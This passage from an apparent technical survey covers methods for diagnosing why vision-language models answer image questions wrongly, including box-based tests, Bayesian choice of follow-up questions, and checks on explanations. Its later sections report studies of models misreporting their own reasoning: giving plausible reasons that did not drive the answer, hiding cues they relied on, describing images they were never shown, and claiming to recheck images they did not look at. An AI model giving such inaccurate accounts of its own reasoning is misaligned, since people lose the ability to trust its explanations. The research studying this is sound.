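Suppose there are 50 pairs, and the boxes differ in 20 of them. If the answer changes in two of those 20, use is 10%. The other 30 pairs do not count, because the boxes don't show that the system registered the change. For BEAF, the boxes differ if the system draws at least one on the original photograph and none on the copy without the object. For the edited images of familiar things, they differ if the number of boxes changes.

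The formula only compares two answers with each other, so it needs no answer key. It also needs no estimate of the prior, because the question and its usual answer are the same for both pictures. The table shows use when the models answered directly and when they localised first, with their own boxes in the prompt before the question.

| Model | Removed objects, direct | Removed objects, localising first | Edited familiar things, direct | Edited familiar things, localising first |
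|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92.2% | 99.7% | 10.9% | 60.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.0% | 99.0% | 24.6% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.2% | 100% | 19.6% | 65.2% |

The contrast between 92% and 11% is strong evidence that the problem is specific to pictures that contradict a prior. The same model, tested in the same way, usually changed its answer when a person or a cup was removed from an ordinary photograph. Step-by-step reasoning raised use on the edited things only from 10.9% to 13.6%, and lowered it on the removed objects from 92% to 85.9%. In some of these chains, the model inferred from the scene that the missing object must be there, for example a horse because the picture showed a mounted police officer.

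The formula counts a changed answer as use even if the new answer is wrong, as when a system answers "four" for the original pig and "six" for the five-legged one. It also counts answers that change by chance, so with an unstable system one should repeat the question on the same picture to see how often the answer changes anyway. Ding and colleagues checked whether mistaken boxes distorted the result. When they counted only pairs in which both sets of boxes were correct, use on the edited things fell from 10.9% to 6.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B and hardly changed for BEAF. They do not report how many pairs these rates are based on.

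### Five outcomes for a single answer

To label individual answers, Ding and colleagues combine the boxes with their written-description test, which replaces the picture with text. This step does need an answer key. For counting questions, the boxes pass if their number is right. For questions about whether an object is present, they pass if a box sufficiently overlaps the real object or, when the object is absent, if there is no box. The last two columns give the results for Qwen3-VL-8B with coarse images and direct answers.

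| Outcome | Boxes | Answer from text | Answer from picture | Edited familiar things | Removed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Right | Any | Right | 2.1% | 75.4% |
| Right without seeing | Wrong | Any | Right | 2.1% | 10.7% |
| Seen, not used | Right | Right | Wrong | 26.5% | 2.1% |
| Think error | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 0.0% | Not tested |
| See error | Wrong | Any | Wrong | 69.3% | 11.8% |

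The low rate of use is compatible with these shares because the rate leaves out pairs in which the boxes did not change, and those pairs produce many of the see errors. This explains how Ding and colleagues can say that the failure on the edited things lies in use, even though 69.3% of the answers fall under their label for perception and only 26.5% under unused perception.

Better perception alone would not have helped much, though. The shares in the table imply that Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly in about 7% of cases when its boxes were right and 3% when they were wrong. With a finer image, the share of right boxes rose from 28.6% to 43.7%, but accuracy rose only from 4.2% to 8.1%. At least 35.6% of the answers were then wrong despite correct boxes. Many of the edited pictures thus seem to involve two faults, and fixing the first mostly exposes the second. The label "see error" doesn't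 show the second fault, because the test sequence stops at the first failure.

For InternVL3.5-8B, 88.6% of the answers about edited things were "see" errors and only 3.6% were "seen but not used", so making this model's answers follow the boxes would help little.

### When boxes help and when they mislead

Localising before answering raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the edited things from 8.1% to 29.8% with fine images. InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy fell from 10.5% to 7.2%, even though its use had more than doubled at the coarse setting. Its answers now followed boxes that were mostly wrong.

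BEAF shows the same danger in a model that draws better boxes. When an object had been removed from an image, Qwen3-VL-8B sometimes still drew a box for it, often where it used to be. Ding and colleagues call these "ghost boxes". On the questions where this happened, the model correctly said that the object was absent 46.7% of the time when it answered directly, but never when it localised first. Over all questions about removed objects, localising first lowered its accuracy from 82.1% to 70.9%.

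Zooming in on the boxed region had similar effects. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on small objects in large photographs from 82.7% to 88.5%, but lowered it to 18.7% on the questions with ghost boxes. It did not help with the edited familiar things. A person should therefore check the boxes before relying on an answer based on them.

It is also unclear why localising first works. Once the list of boxes is in the prompt, a model can count its entries to get the number of legs without looking at the picture again. The improvement may therefore come from having the information in words, as with the supplied descriptions.

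*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) supports this possibility. The researchers gave models extra crops or enlarged views of the altered region, without telling them what to look for. The more helpful of the two views raised accuracy on altered pictures by 4.5 points for GPT-5 and 11.8 for Claude Sonnet 4, but lowered it for five of the six open models. On counting questions, even the better view lowered average accuracy by 3.1 points. A clearer view of the extra leg therefore does not reliably make a model count it, although these prompts deliberately reminded the models of the usual fact, so the priors were stronger than in ordinary use.

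### Swapping the remedies

Ding and colleagues used a finer image for questions with wrong boxes and step-by-step reasoning for questions that the model could not answer from text. When they swapped these remedies, accuracy fell from 72% to 56% on the geometry problems and from 80.6% to 58.6% on small objects.

Swapping the remedies is a harsh comparison because it gives every question the remedy that should help least. A fairer comparison assigns the same mix of remedies at random, which gave 63.7% on the geometry problems and 76.8% on small objects. Choosing remedies by diagnosis scored about 8 points higher on geometry and 4 points higher on small objects.

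The test was uninformative on the edited images of familiar things. Accuracy was 7.5% with the recommended remedies, 9.3% with the swapped ones and 7.0% with the random mix, differences within the noise. This experiment did not include localising first as a remedy, so the swap supports only the labels for perception and reasoning errors. The evidence for "seen, not used" comes from the separate experiment with localising first.

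### Does drawing boxes use the same ability as answering?

The method assumes that boxes reveal what the system had available when it answered, but drawing boxes and giving a number may be different abilities, each with its own errors. For InternVL3.5-8B, they almost certainly are. On questions about small objects, its boxes were right only 0.5% of the time, yet it answered 52.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 35.1% without the image. It must have seen some of the objects it failed to box. The label "right without seeing", which covers 52.4% of its answers there, is therefore misleading, and many of its "see error" labels may be too.

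In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied how marking relates to counting by letting nine models place numbered tags on a picture, look at the result, add more tags and then state a total. On a mix of dot patterns and crowded photographs, Claude Sonnet 5 left 78% of the objects without a correctly placed tag. Yet it counted 72% of the dot patterns correctly when it answered directly. A model can therefore mark objects poorly even when it perceives them fairly well.

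On crowded photographs, the number of tags a model placed matched its direct answer for only 10–53% of the pictures, depending on the model. Even when the tags were visible, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a total that matched the number of tags only 51% of the time. Mismatches between boxes and answers are therefore common even when no familiar count is involved, though counting dozens of objects is much harder than counting legs.

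Models that point precisely behaved differently. Jia and colleagues secretly deleted one correct tag and returned the picture. Gemini 3.7 Flash put the missing tag back in 84% of cases, and its total usually matched the tags visible at the end. For such a model, the marks determine the answer that follows them. This does not show how the model reaches the answer that needs explaining, the one it gives when nobody asks for marks.

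One can check for this problem by first giving the system ordinary pictures of similar difficulty. If it draws correct boxes around the legs of unedited animals and its answers match the boxes, its pointing is probably good enough for the test. If it can't box the legs of a normal pig, its boxes on the five-legged pig are weak evidence of what it saw.

### What else can count as unused perception

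"Seen, not used" is partly a catch-all category. An answer gets this label if the boxes and the answer from text are right but the answer from the picture is wrong, whatever the reason. The number of boxes can be right even if their positions are wrong. The answer may also be unstable, or the scoring program may parse it incorrectly.

The text test offers little protection on the edited familiar things, because the text states the count. Qwen3-VL-8B passed it 100% of the time when answering directly, so a think error was impossible. Repeating the main question and checking the box positions rule out some of these alternatives. The case for unused perception is much stronger if localising first also corrects the answer.

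In a see error, the system may likewise have perceived something it didn't use. The encoder may pass on enough information about the fifth leg even though the system draws only four boxes, and internal probes by Vo, Dang and colleagues suggest that this happens. A prior may influence the boxes as well as the answer, so the boxes don't reliably show what the system took in.

Editing tools can also leave blurred edges or odd shadows, which may lead a system to take the extra leg for a tail or a smudge. Sun and colleagues caution that they cannot rule out such effects in their pictures. Lan, Sun and colleagues repeated their test with 20 edited photographs of real objects, and Gemini 3.5 Flash got six right (30%), against 26% on the generated pictures. With only 20 cases, the true rate could lie between about 12% and 54%. The photographs also went through the same kind of editing as the generated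 pictures, so this control tests whether generated scenes cause the failures but not whether the edits do.

A better control uses the same tool to make a change that should not matter. For the pig, one could redraw the tail or an existing leg, leaving the count at four. If the boxes or the answer change anyway, the editing itself affects the system. It also helps to have people count the legs in the edited picture without knowing what was changed, as the participants in *CounterCount* did.

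Large studies need annotated objects and answer keys to score the boxes, but somebody investigating one error can check them by eye. Getting the second picture is harder. For a photograph of a real five-legged animal, the investigator would have to erase a leg cleanly and then compare the boxes and answers for both versions. If the system draws five boxes for the original and four for the edited version but answers "four" both times, it detected the extra leg and did not use it. If it draws four boxes both times, a perception error is more likely, and the next thing to try is sending a larger crop of the legs.

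## Choosing the next question and combining the answers

Every follow-up question takes effort, since somebody has to check boxes, write a description or edit a picture, so investigators need a way to choose the next one. They also need a way to combine the replies, because any single reply may be a lucky guess or a slip.

### Battery, tree or adaptive sequence

With a fixed battery, the investigator asks the system the same questions for every error. With a fixed decision tree, each reply determines the next question, following branches drawn up in advance. In an adaptive sequence, the investigator works out after each reply which of the available questions would help most.

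A battery takes the most calls, but its results can be compared across errors because every error gets the same tests. A single wrong reply also matters less than in a tree, where it can decide the outcome. *MYOPIA* (Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues, 2026) had three VLMs classify pictures by answering the questions of a fixed tree, with each question asked in a fresh session. On all four sets of pictures, every model did 4 to 65 percentage points worse than when asked for the class directly, and the trees took 2.5 to 6.3 times as many calls.

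One reason is that a wrong reply sends the picture down a branch that doesn't contain the right class, and no later reply can correct this. On photographs of everyday objects, GPT-4o answered 89.3% of the individual questions correctly, and the three models needed an average of 6.3 questions per photograph. If mistakes are independent, GPT-4o would answer that many questions without a mistake about 49% of the time, which is close to the 46.7% it scored with the tree. It scored 72.8% when asked directly.

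Diagnostic trees are shorter but have the same weakness. Ding and colleagues stop when the boxes are wrong, and Vo and colleagues never ask the main question if the model fails to recognise the object, so a mistake on the first test determines the label. In an adaptive sequence, a misleading reply also affects which questions follow, but later replies can correct for it if the investigator keeps a probability for every source.

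### Bayes' rule and expected information gain

Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each source after a reply:

P(s | a) = P(a | s) · P(s) / P(a), where P(a) = Σ P(a | s) · P(s).

Here s is a possible source of the error and a is the reply. P(s) is the prior, the probability assigned to s before the reply. P(a | s) is the likelihood, the chance of getting this reply if s is the true source. P(a) is the overall chance of the reply, summed over all possible sources. P(s | a) is the updated probability of s after the reply.

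Suppose a system has answered "four" about the five-legged pig, and the investigator is considering two tests. In one, the system draws a box around every leg. In the other, the investigator asks the question again with a text description ("two front legs and three hind legs") in place of the picture. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Source | Prior | Chance of correct boxes | Chance of a correct answer from text |
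|---|---|---|---|
| Leg not seen | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Leg seen but not used | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reasoning error | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The expected information gain of a question q is the average reduction in uncertainty about the source:

gain(q) = H(S) − Σ P(a) · H(S | a).

S is the unknown source and the sum runs over the possible replies. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits: H(S) = −Σ P(s) · log₂ P(s). A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has none. H(S | a) is the entropy that remains after reply a. An equivalent form is easier to calculate:

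gain(q) = H(A) − Σ P(s) · H(A | s).

A is the reply before anyone has seen it, so H(A) measures how unpredictable the reply is. H(A | s) measures how unpredictable it would still be if the source were known. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a game of guessing a person's identity. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" is hard to predict (0.89 bits), but it would be almost as hard for someone who knew the person's identity (0.88 bits), so the question gains only 0.01 bits. "Is this person European?" gains 0.80 bits, because the answer is uncertain now but would be nearly certain if the person's identity were known.

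For the pig, the overall chance of correct boxes is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48, which has an entropy of 0.999 bits. Knowing the source would reduce this to an average of 0.520 bits, so the gain from asking for boxes is 0.48 bits. The chance of a correct answer from text is 0.785, and the gain from asking that question is 0.751 − 0.428 = 0.32 bits. The question about boxes therefore comes first. If the description said "five legs", a correct answer from text would be almost certain under all three sources, and the gain from the text question would be close to zero.

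If the boxes are correct, the probabilities become 0.10 for "not seen", 0.56 for "seen but not used" and 0.33 for a reasoning error. The gain from the text question rises to 0.38 bits, but it would be only 0.17 bits if the boxes were wrong. If the answer from text is correct too, the three probabilities become 0.15, 0.75 and 0.10. The table shows all four combinations.

| Boxes | Answer from text | How often | Not seen | Seen but not used | Reasoning error |
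|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 32% | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Right | Wrong | 16% | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Wrong | Right | 46% | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6% | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.56 |

The most probable source is the correct one 50% of the time before any test, 72% after the box test and 83% after both tests. The order of the tests matters only if the investigator might stop after the first reply.

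With the same numbers, a good tree can ask fewer questions and lose little accuracy. A tree that stops and answers "not seen" when the boxes are wrong asks 1.48 questions on average instead of 2, and its label is right 82% of the time instead of 83%. It loses accuracy only in the 6% of cases where both replies would be wrong, because the second reply would have made a reasoning error the more likely source.

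The tree's results are harder to compare across errors, though. The system would fail the text question in 21.5% of all cases, but in 33% of the cases where the tree asks it, because the boxes in those cases are already known to be correct, which makes a reasoning error more likely. To compare models, it is therefore better to ask a small fixed set of questions about every error and choose only the extra questions adaptively.

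### Where the method comes from

de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, developed this way of choosing tests for broken digital circuits. Their program, the General Diagnostic Engine, keeps a list of candidates, each a set of parts that may have failed, and proposes the measurement that leaves the lowest expected entropy. In one example, four inverters stand in a row and the last one gives the wrong output. If all are equally likely to fail, the best place to measure is the middle of the row, as in a binary search. If the first inverter is more likely to fail than the others, it is better to measure directly behind it.

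The program looks only one measurement ahead, because working out the best full sequence would take too much computing. It also assumes that all measurements take the same amount of work, but follow-up questions don't. Asking for boxes takes a minute, while editing a leg out of a photograph may take an hour, so comparing the gain per minute of work makes more sense.

De Kleer and Williams also assume that measuring a circuit does not affect it and that a value, once measured, stays the same. Both assumptions fit VLMs poorly, because earlier questions can influence later answers and the same question can get different answers. Asking each question in a fresh session helps with the first problem, and repeating questions helps with the second.

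Their program can also consider several faults at once, which the pig example leaves out. One could add a fourth source for the case, apparently common among edited pictures, in which the system misses the extra leg and would not have used it anyway. The boxes and the text question could not distinguish this combination from "not seen", because a system with either problem would respond the same way. A larger crop might distinguish them, because it would correct the answer only if the system had merely failed to see the leg.

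*Efficient Test Selection in Active Diagnosis via Entropy Approximation* (2012) applies the idea to finding faults in computer networks, and Rodler, Schmid and Schekotihin (2017) compare other rules for choosing measurements.

*Visual Turing test for computer vision systems* (Geman, Geman and colleagues, 2015) applies a related idea to pictures. A program proposes yes/no questions about a photograph, and a human operator gives the correct answer or rejects the question as ambiguous. The first questions establish, for example, that exactly one person is in a certain area. Later questions ask about that person's properties, and then about relations to other objects. The program chooses each question so that "yes" and "no" are about equally likely, given the earlier questions and their correct answers. A system that answers without using the picture should therefore score only about 50%.

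The test measures how well a system sees, and its questions are unpredictable with regard to the picture rather than the source of an error. Each question depends on the operator's answers to earlier ones, so the system's mistakes don't affect which question comes next. A diagnostic sequence has to depend on the system's own answers, so mistakes in them can affect which questions follow.

Evenly balanced questions may also be harder to answer. In the trees of Mesabah and colleagues, models averaged 81.6% on questions that divided the remaining classes fairly evenly and 88.2% on lopsided ones, though the link is weak and comes from only four trees. The formula for the gain accounts for unreliable replies through the term H(A | s), but only if the likelihoods are realistic.

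### Where the probabilities could come from

De Kleer and Williams needed to know only how often each part fails. They could calculate the likelihoods from the circuit's design, which shows what each measurement should be if a given part is broken. Nobody has such a design for a VLM, so the likelihoods have to come from experience with similar cases.

Creating errors with a known source is one way to estimate how often each source leads to a given follow-up answer. For example, one can blur the fifth leg in an image until people can no longer make it out, then ask the system for boxes around the legs and count how often it still draws five. This is harder for unused perception, where the system sees the leg but ignores it, because no edit guarantees that both happen.

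Another option is to label errors by the repair that works, for example as "not seen" if a larger crop alone corrects the answer. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores diagnoses of failed AI agents similarly, by replaying the task with the proposed repair. It found that diagnoses of individual failures were far less reproducible than a model's overall score, so estimates made this way need many cases. Some errors can also be corrected by more than one repair, as in the study by Yang and colleagues, and these errors would need a shared label.

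Published results need caution when used as priors. Among Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers about edited familiar things, Ding and colleagues' labels work out at 72% "see error", 28% "seen, not used" and no reasoning errors. These are shares of test results, so using them as priors assumes that the tests are never wrong. The zero is especially harmful because Bayes' rule can't raise it, whatever the later replies. The shares that Vo and colleagues report for factual questions need the same caution.

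The likelihoods also differ between systems. InternVL3.5-8B often answered correctly about small objects that it failed to box, so its wrong boxes are very weak evidence that it missed something.

If the numbers are guesses, the investigator can vary them to see how much the conclusions change. Suppose a system that missed the fifth leg still draws five boxes 30% of the time instead of 10%. The gain from the boxes then falls from 0.48 to 0.26 bits, so the text question should come first. After two correct replies, the probability of "seen but not used" is 0.58 instead of 0.75. Writing down the likelihoods before asking any questions prevents the investigator from adjusting them to fit a favourite explanation.

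The list of sources should also include "something else", such as a scoring problem. This source doesn't predict any particular reply, so we can treat every reply as equally likely under it, as de Kleer and Williams do for candidates that make no prediction. If "something else" has a prior of 0.1 and gives each reply a 50% chance, "seen but not used" has a final probability of 0.69.

### Replies that are not independent

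Multiplying the likelihoods of two replies is correct only if, for any given source of error, the two replies are independent. Replies to similar tests often are not. Suppose the system has passed both tests and the investigator adds two more, asking it to put a numbered dot on each leg and then to outline each leg. If both new replies are correct and the investigator treats them as independent, with the same likelihoods as the boxes, the probability of "seen but not used" rises from 0.75 to 0.90. But if a system that gets the boxes right always gets the dots and outlines right too, the extra replies add no information, and the probability should stay at 0.75.

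Partial dependence between the replies also has a large effect. If the boxes and dots are both correct, treating the two replies as independent gives a 1.3% probability that the system did not see the leg. If the second reply merely repeats the first result half of the time, the correct probability is 6.4%.

Repeating a question has the same problem, because a stable error will recur. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLM that was asked about a woman's clothes. In four of five replies, the VLM said that her jeans were over her boots. When the question named the boots first, it said in all five replies that the boots were over the jeans. The reference answer was that the jeans and boots were next to each other.

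The simplest safeguard is to count all pointing tests as one piece of evidence. With enough cases where the source of the error is known, one can instead measure how often each combination of replies occurs and use that frequency as the likelihood. Tests that would fail for different reasons, such as boxes and an edited picture, are better still.

### When to stop

De Kleer and Williams suggest stopping when one candidate reaches a probability of about 0.9, or higher if a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences. In their own example, a threshold of 0.9 would end the search too early. A circuit of three multipliers and two adders gives one output of 10 instead of 12, while its other output is correct. After one further measurement, the probability that a particular adder is the only broken part is 0.942, which is enough to stop. But the next measurement shows that one of the multipliers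 is broken. After another, the most probable candidate, at 0.970, is that multiplier together with the other adder. The second output had been correct only because the two faults cancelled out.

De Kleer and Williams chose this case because it is unusual, and a diagnosis with a probability of 0.942 should be wrong about 6% of the time. But a rule based on expected gain could easily have ended the measurements at the same point, since the one that overturned the diagnosis had an expected gain of only about 0.14 bits. If an error is important enough, one more question of a different kind is worth asking even when its expected gain is small.

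For most errors, the diagnosis matters because it determines the repair, so the investigator can stop asking questions when further replies would not change which repair to try. After two correct replies about the pig, the probability of "seen but not used" is 0.75, which is below the threshold. The matching repair takes one more call, in which the system locates the legs first and then answers. If this corrects the answer, the investigator has both a repair and further evidence for the diagnosis, although that evidence overlaps with the earlier boxes. If it doesn't, the investigator should lower the probability and continue. A repair that takes much more work, such as retraining the encoder, needs much stronger evidence.

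### Language models as questioners

A language model could choose the questions instead of a person, and guessing games give some idea of how well models do this. In *GuessingGame* (2025), one model tries to identify a hidden object by questioning another, and games in which the information gain was one standard deviation higher were 43% shorter. But models do not reliably find questions with high information gain themselves. When Choudhury and colleagues had a program estimate the gain of each question a model proposed and ask the one with the highest estimate, the success rate in 20 Questions was on average 37.4 percentage points higher than when the model chose. They also found that models put too much weight on a few possibilities and often suggested ones that earlier answers had already ruled out.

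Training can help, at least on a familiar task. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained a small model to imitate a program that asks the question with the highest expected gain. The model's success rate at working out hidden logic circuits rose from 0% to 93%. Imitating this program worked better than imitating one that chose questions at random, but the skill did not carry over to a new kind of task.

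Pictures are harder because the replies are less reliable. In their October 2026 benchmark, Nguyen and colleagues gave text-only models 1,000 multiple-choice questions about pictures the models could not see. The models had to question a small VLM, which answered each query five times. For each query, they received one of the replies and the number that agreed with it. The researchers had picked main questions that the VLM usually got wrong but that at least one person had solved by questioning the VLM without seeing the picture.

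The best model accuracy in any category was 67.7%, while people scored between 69% and 92%. The selection favours people, and the strongest models of late 2026 did not take part. People began by asking for a general description of the scene 97% of the time, compared with 38% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. It later asked questions that only sought confirmation, such as "Is it true that...", in 23% of cases, compared with 13% for people. It was told to answer once it was at least 90% confident, but its average stated confidence was higher for wrong answers (93%) than for right ones (89%). A stopping rule should therefore not rely on a model's stated probability.

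Asking a model to estimate the information gain itself did not solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method in which the model drafts several questions, predicts the likely replies and estimates how each reply would change its beliefs. For Qwen3.5-122B, the strongest questioner overall, this method was less accurate in all six settings than instructing the model to track its beliefs and cross-check doubtful replies. With one VLM, the method scored 29% on questions about charts, compared with 60% for the instruction. A likely reason is that the estimate is only as good as the likelihoods used to calculate it, which the model had to guess.

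In *Generalizing Visual Question Answering from Synthetic to Human-Written Questions* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 answered questions about computer-drawn scenes by querying a specialised VQA model. In 48% of the failures, GPT-4 had missed a key question or jumped to a conclusion after asking irrelevant ones. Wrong replies from the VQA model accounted for 25%. Accuracy was 75.8% when GPT-4 asked up to 20 questions one at a time and 63.1% when it asked them all at once, so seeing each reply before choosing the next question helped. Raising the limit to 30 questions did not improve accuracy further.

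Both studies are about solving image questions, not diagnosing errors. A questioner seeking the right answer can stop once it knows how many legs the pig has, but a diagnostician already knows that and needs to find out why the system got it wrong. No published study appears to have tested whether adaptive questioning finds the source of VQA errors better than a fixed battery or tree of questions. *CUADebug* (2026) does something similar for agents that operate a computer. Its program investigates failed runs, choosing which step to inspect next until it can identify the step that caused the failure. However, it examines a record of the run rather than asking the agent new questions.

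A direct test would need errors whose sources the researchers had planted. Each method would get the same number of questions and be scored on how often it identified the planted source. The test should include many possible sources and questions, because an adaptive method can gain almost nothing with only two questions, as in the pig example.

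## Asking the system for its reasons

When a system says the five-legged pig has four legs, most people first ask, "Why did you say that?" The question takes one call, needs no edited picture and usually gets a fluent reply. Unlike most follow-up questions, it has to be asked in the original conversation, and some systems may treat it as a challenge and change their answer.

People also read the reasoning a model wrote before its answer, or give the transcript to a second model and ask it to name the type of error. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) distinguishes explanations written after the answer, which depend on it, from reasoning written before the answer, which can affect it. The paper also found that the usual measures of a good explanation, such as how plausible it is and how well it supports the answer, were poor guides to whether the answer was right.

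### Why a plausible reason can be false

A VLM writes an explanation as it writes any other text, with its answer already in the transcript, so the explanation need not match the process that produced the answer. The same weights also produce both, so if a language prior led the system to answer "four", that prior also makes "I can see two front legs and two hind legs" a likely explanation, even if the system never counted anything.

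The problem may be worse when the system can see its own answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a text-only model was much less likely to keep an earlier answer when told that another model had given it. It may therefore help to present the answer as someone else's and ask what supports it, although the experiment measured whether the model changed its answer, not how well it explained it.

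People give false reasons too, without meaning to deceive. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants chose a face and were then given a different one. At most 26% noticed the swap, and the rest gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

### Explanations given after the answer

Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, tested explanations by changing the evidence they cited. (They are not the team behind *See, Think, Use*.) Each model answered a question about a picture and then explained its answer. A language model picked up to two visual details from the explanation, an image editor changed them, and the model answered and explained again. In one example, a model identified a racket by its strings. After the editor replaced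 the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

A model passes if both its new answer and its new explanation fit the edited picture. The answer can stay the same. For example, a model that identified a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen can still identify it after the headlights are edited out, as long as the new explanation omits them. On 300 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score, 0.60 out of 1, and Gemma3-27B the lowest, 0.44. Gemini's score fell to 0.54 when GPT-5.2 replaced a Qwen model in picking out the details and judging the replies, so the exact scores depend on which model does this.

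A model can fail this test even if its first explanation was true. It may have identified the racket by its strings and then failed to detect that they were gone in the second picture, which would be a perception error. Asking in a fresh session what the racket's surface looks like would help distinguish such an error from a false explanation. Passing the test shows only that these particular edits exposed no inconsistency, as Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues point out.

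Stated rules are easier to check than stated reasons, because a rule implies an answer for every picture. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) coloured in varying shares of black-and-white drawings and asked models what colour the object was. They also asked how much of an object has to be red for it to be called red. In one case, GPT-5-mini set the threshold at 50%, noted that the apple was mostly white and answered "red". For objects with a strong colour association, its answers contradicted its stated rule in nearly 60% of cases. GPT-5-mini estimated the coloured share accurately when asked directly, so poor perception doesn't explain the contradictions. The models followed their rules more often for plain shapes, which have no usual colour.

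The stated rules also changed with the picture. Qwen3.5-9B gave a threshold of about 30% when shown an uncoloured drawing of a familiar object, but above 60% when shown a fully coloured one. A rule that changes this much is very unlikely to determine the model's answers.

Nemitz and colleagues conclude that people do follow their rules, which seems too generous. People who stated a threshold before seeing the drawings said 60% on average, but then answered as if it were about 33%. The researchers attribute the gap to people overestimating coloured areas, but in the research they cite, people overestimate by 10–20% in simple displays, which is too little to explain the whole gap. People's answers were at least consistent with some fixed threshold, and familiar objects affected them no differently than plain shapes did.

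### Reasoning written before the answer

Reasoning written before the answer can at least influence it, but may leave out what mattered most. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) asked 12 vision-language models which of two objects in a picture was closer to the camera, and added misleading cues. These were either in the text, such as a hint or asterisks around one option, or in the picture, such as a printed hint or a thicker box around one object. When a cue changed a model's answer, they used GPT-4.1 to check whether the model's reasoning mentioned relying on it.

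Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning acknowledged cues far more often than the other models, which hardly ever did. But even the reasoning models acknowledged image cues less often than text cues, and they almost never mentioned the thickness of a box or whether an object was on the left or right. Some acknowledgements may be missing from the data, because OpenAI's o4-mini supplied only a summary of its reasoning and the Gemini models had to write theirs out in the reply.

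The same researchers also studied naturally occurring cues in photographs. When models classified birds as water birds or land birds, they acknowledged using the background in 41–94% of cases, depending on the model. When they judged whether a celebrity was blond, they acknowledged using the person's gender in at most 1% of cases. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. But gender also had less influence on the models' answers. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a misleading background lowered accuracy by 32 points, while a misleading gender lowered it by only 3.

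Newer models can also attribute their answers to things that had no effect. *A Heart Means Recursion* (Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a programming task that could be solved with a loop or with recursion, in which a function calls itself. The models were also shown an irrelevant coloured shape. A red heart moved Claude Opus 4.7 from never using recursion to always using it. Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed the shape as irrelevant in 71.5% of its traces for shapes that changed its behaviour. GPT-5.4 often made the opposite mistake. In 74.7% of its traces for shapes that had no effect, it claimed that the shape had determined the solution.

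The 71.5% is probably too high. Tartaglini and colleagues counted a shape as influential if it changed the share of recursive solutions by at least 10 points, but with 20 solutions per shape, a share near 40% can easily move that much by chance. Gemini may have been right to dismiss some of these shapes. But the result for the heart is too large to be noise. The models also did no better when asked directly whether each shape suggested recursion or a loop, as their answers correlated only weakly with the shape's actual effect (r = 0.22 to 0.31).

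### Describing and rechecking without looking

Models can give reasons full of visual detail without seeing a picture, so such detail doesn't show that the system looked at the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching an image. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. They often described an image that would justify their answer, and the researchers saw no noticeable difference between these descriptions and those of real pictures.

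The models may still use pictures when they have them, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim otherwise. The behaviour also depends on training. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reduced the rate of such replies to blank or mismatched images from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten models, although the trained models sometimes refused to answer about valid images. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that a reply alone can't show whether the model used the image, so it compares the reply with the one the model gives to the same question without the image. Explanations can be checked the same way. If a system cites "two front legs and two hind legs" without a picture, the same words are not evidence of what it saw when it is given one.

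Reasoning models often write that they are checking the image again. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models actually do. They let a model reason about one picture, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", and secretly replaced the picture with a similar one that had a different answer. A model that looked again should have noticed the change. The table shows accuracy on the second picture for two of the 15 models.

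| Model | Second picture alone | After its own "let me check" | After a user's request to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The last column shows that the models could still use the picture after long reasoning, but usually did so only when the request came from the user in a new turn. The swap is unusual because it makes the model's earlier statements about the decisive details wrong even if it read the first picture correctly. If the picture hasn't changed, a second look may just repeat a correct first reading. But if the first reading was wrong, the model's statement that it has checked is little reassurance. Shi, Yang and colleagues could not test closed models, which don't let an experimenter continue their reasoning with a new picture.

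### What written reasoning can still reveal

Despite these problems, reasoning often contains a specific claim about the picture that someone can check. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found in *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?* that in 42% of samples, a model's reasoning contained contradictory statements about the same detail. One model correctly wrote that a beach sign pointed left, but later wrote that all the signs pointed right and gave an answer that matched the later statement. Later statements were no more accurate than earlier ones, as 4.2% of statements changed from right to wrong and 4.0% from wrong to right.

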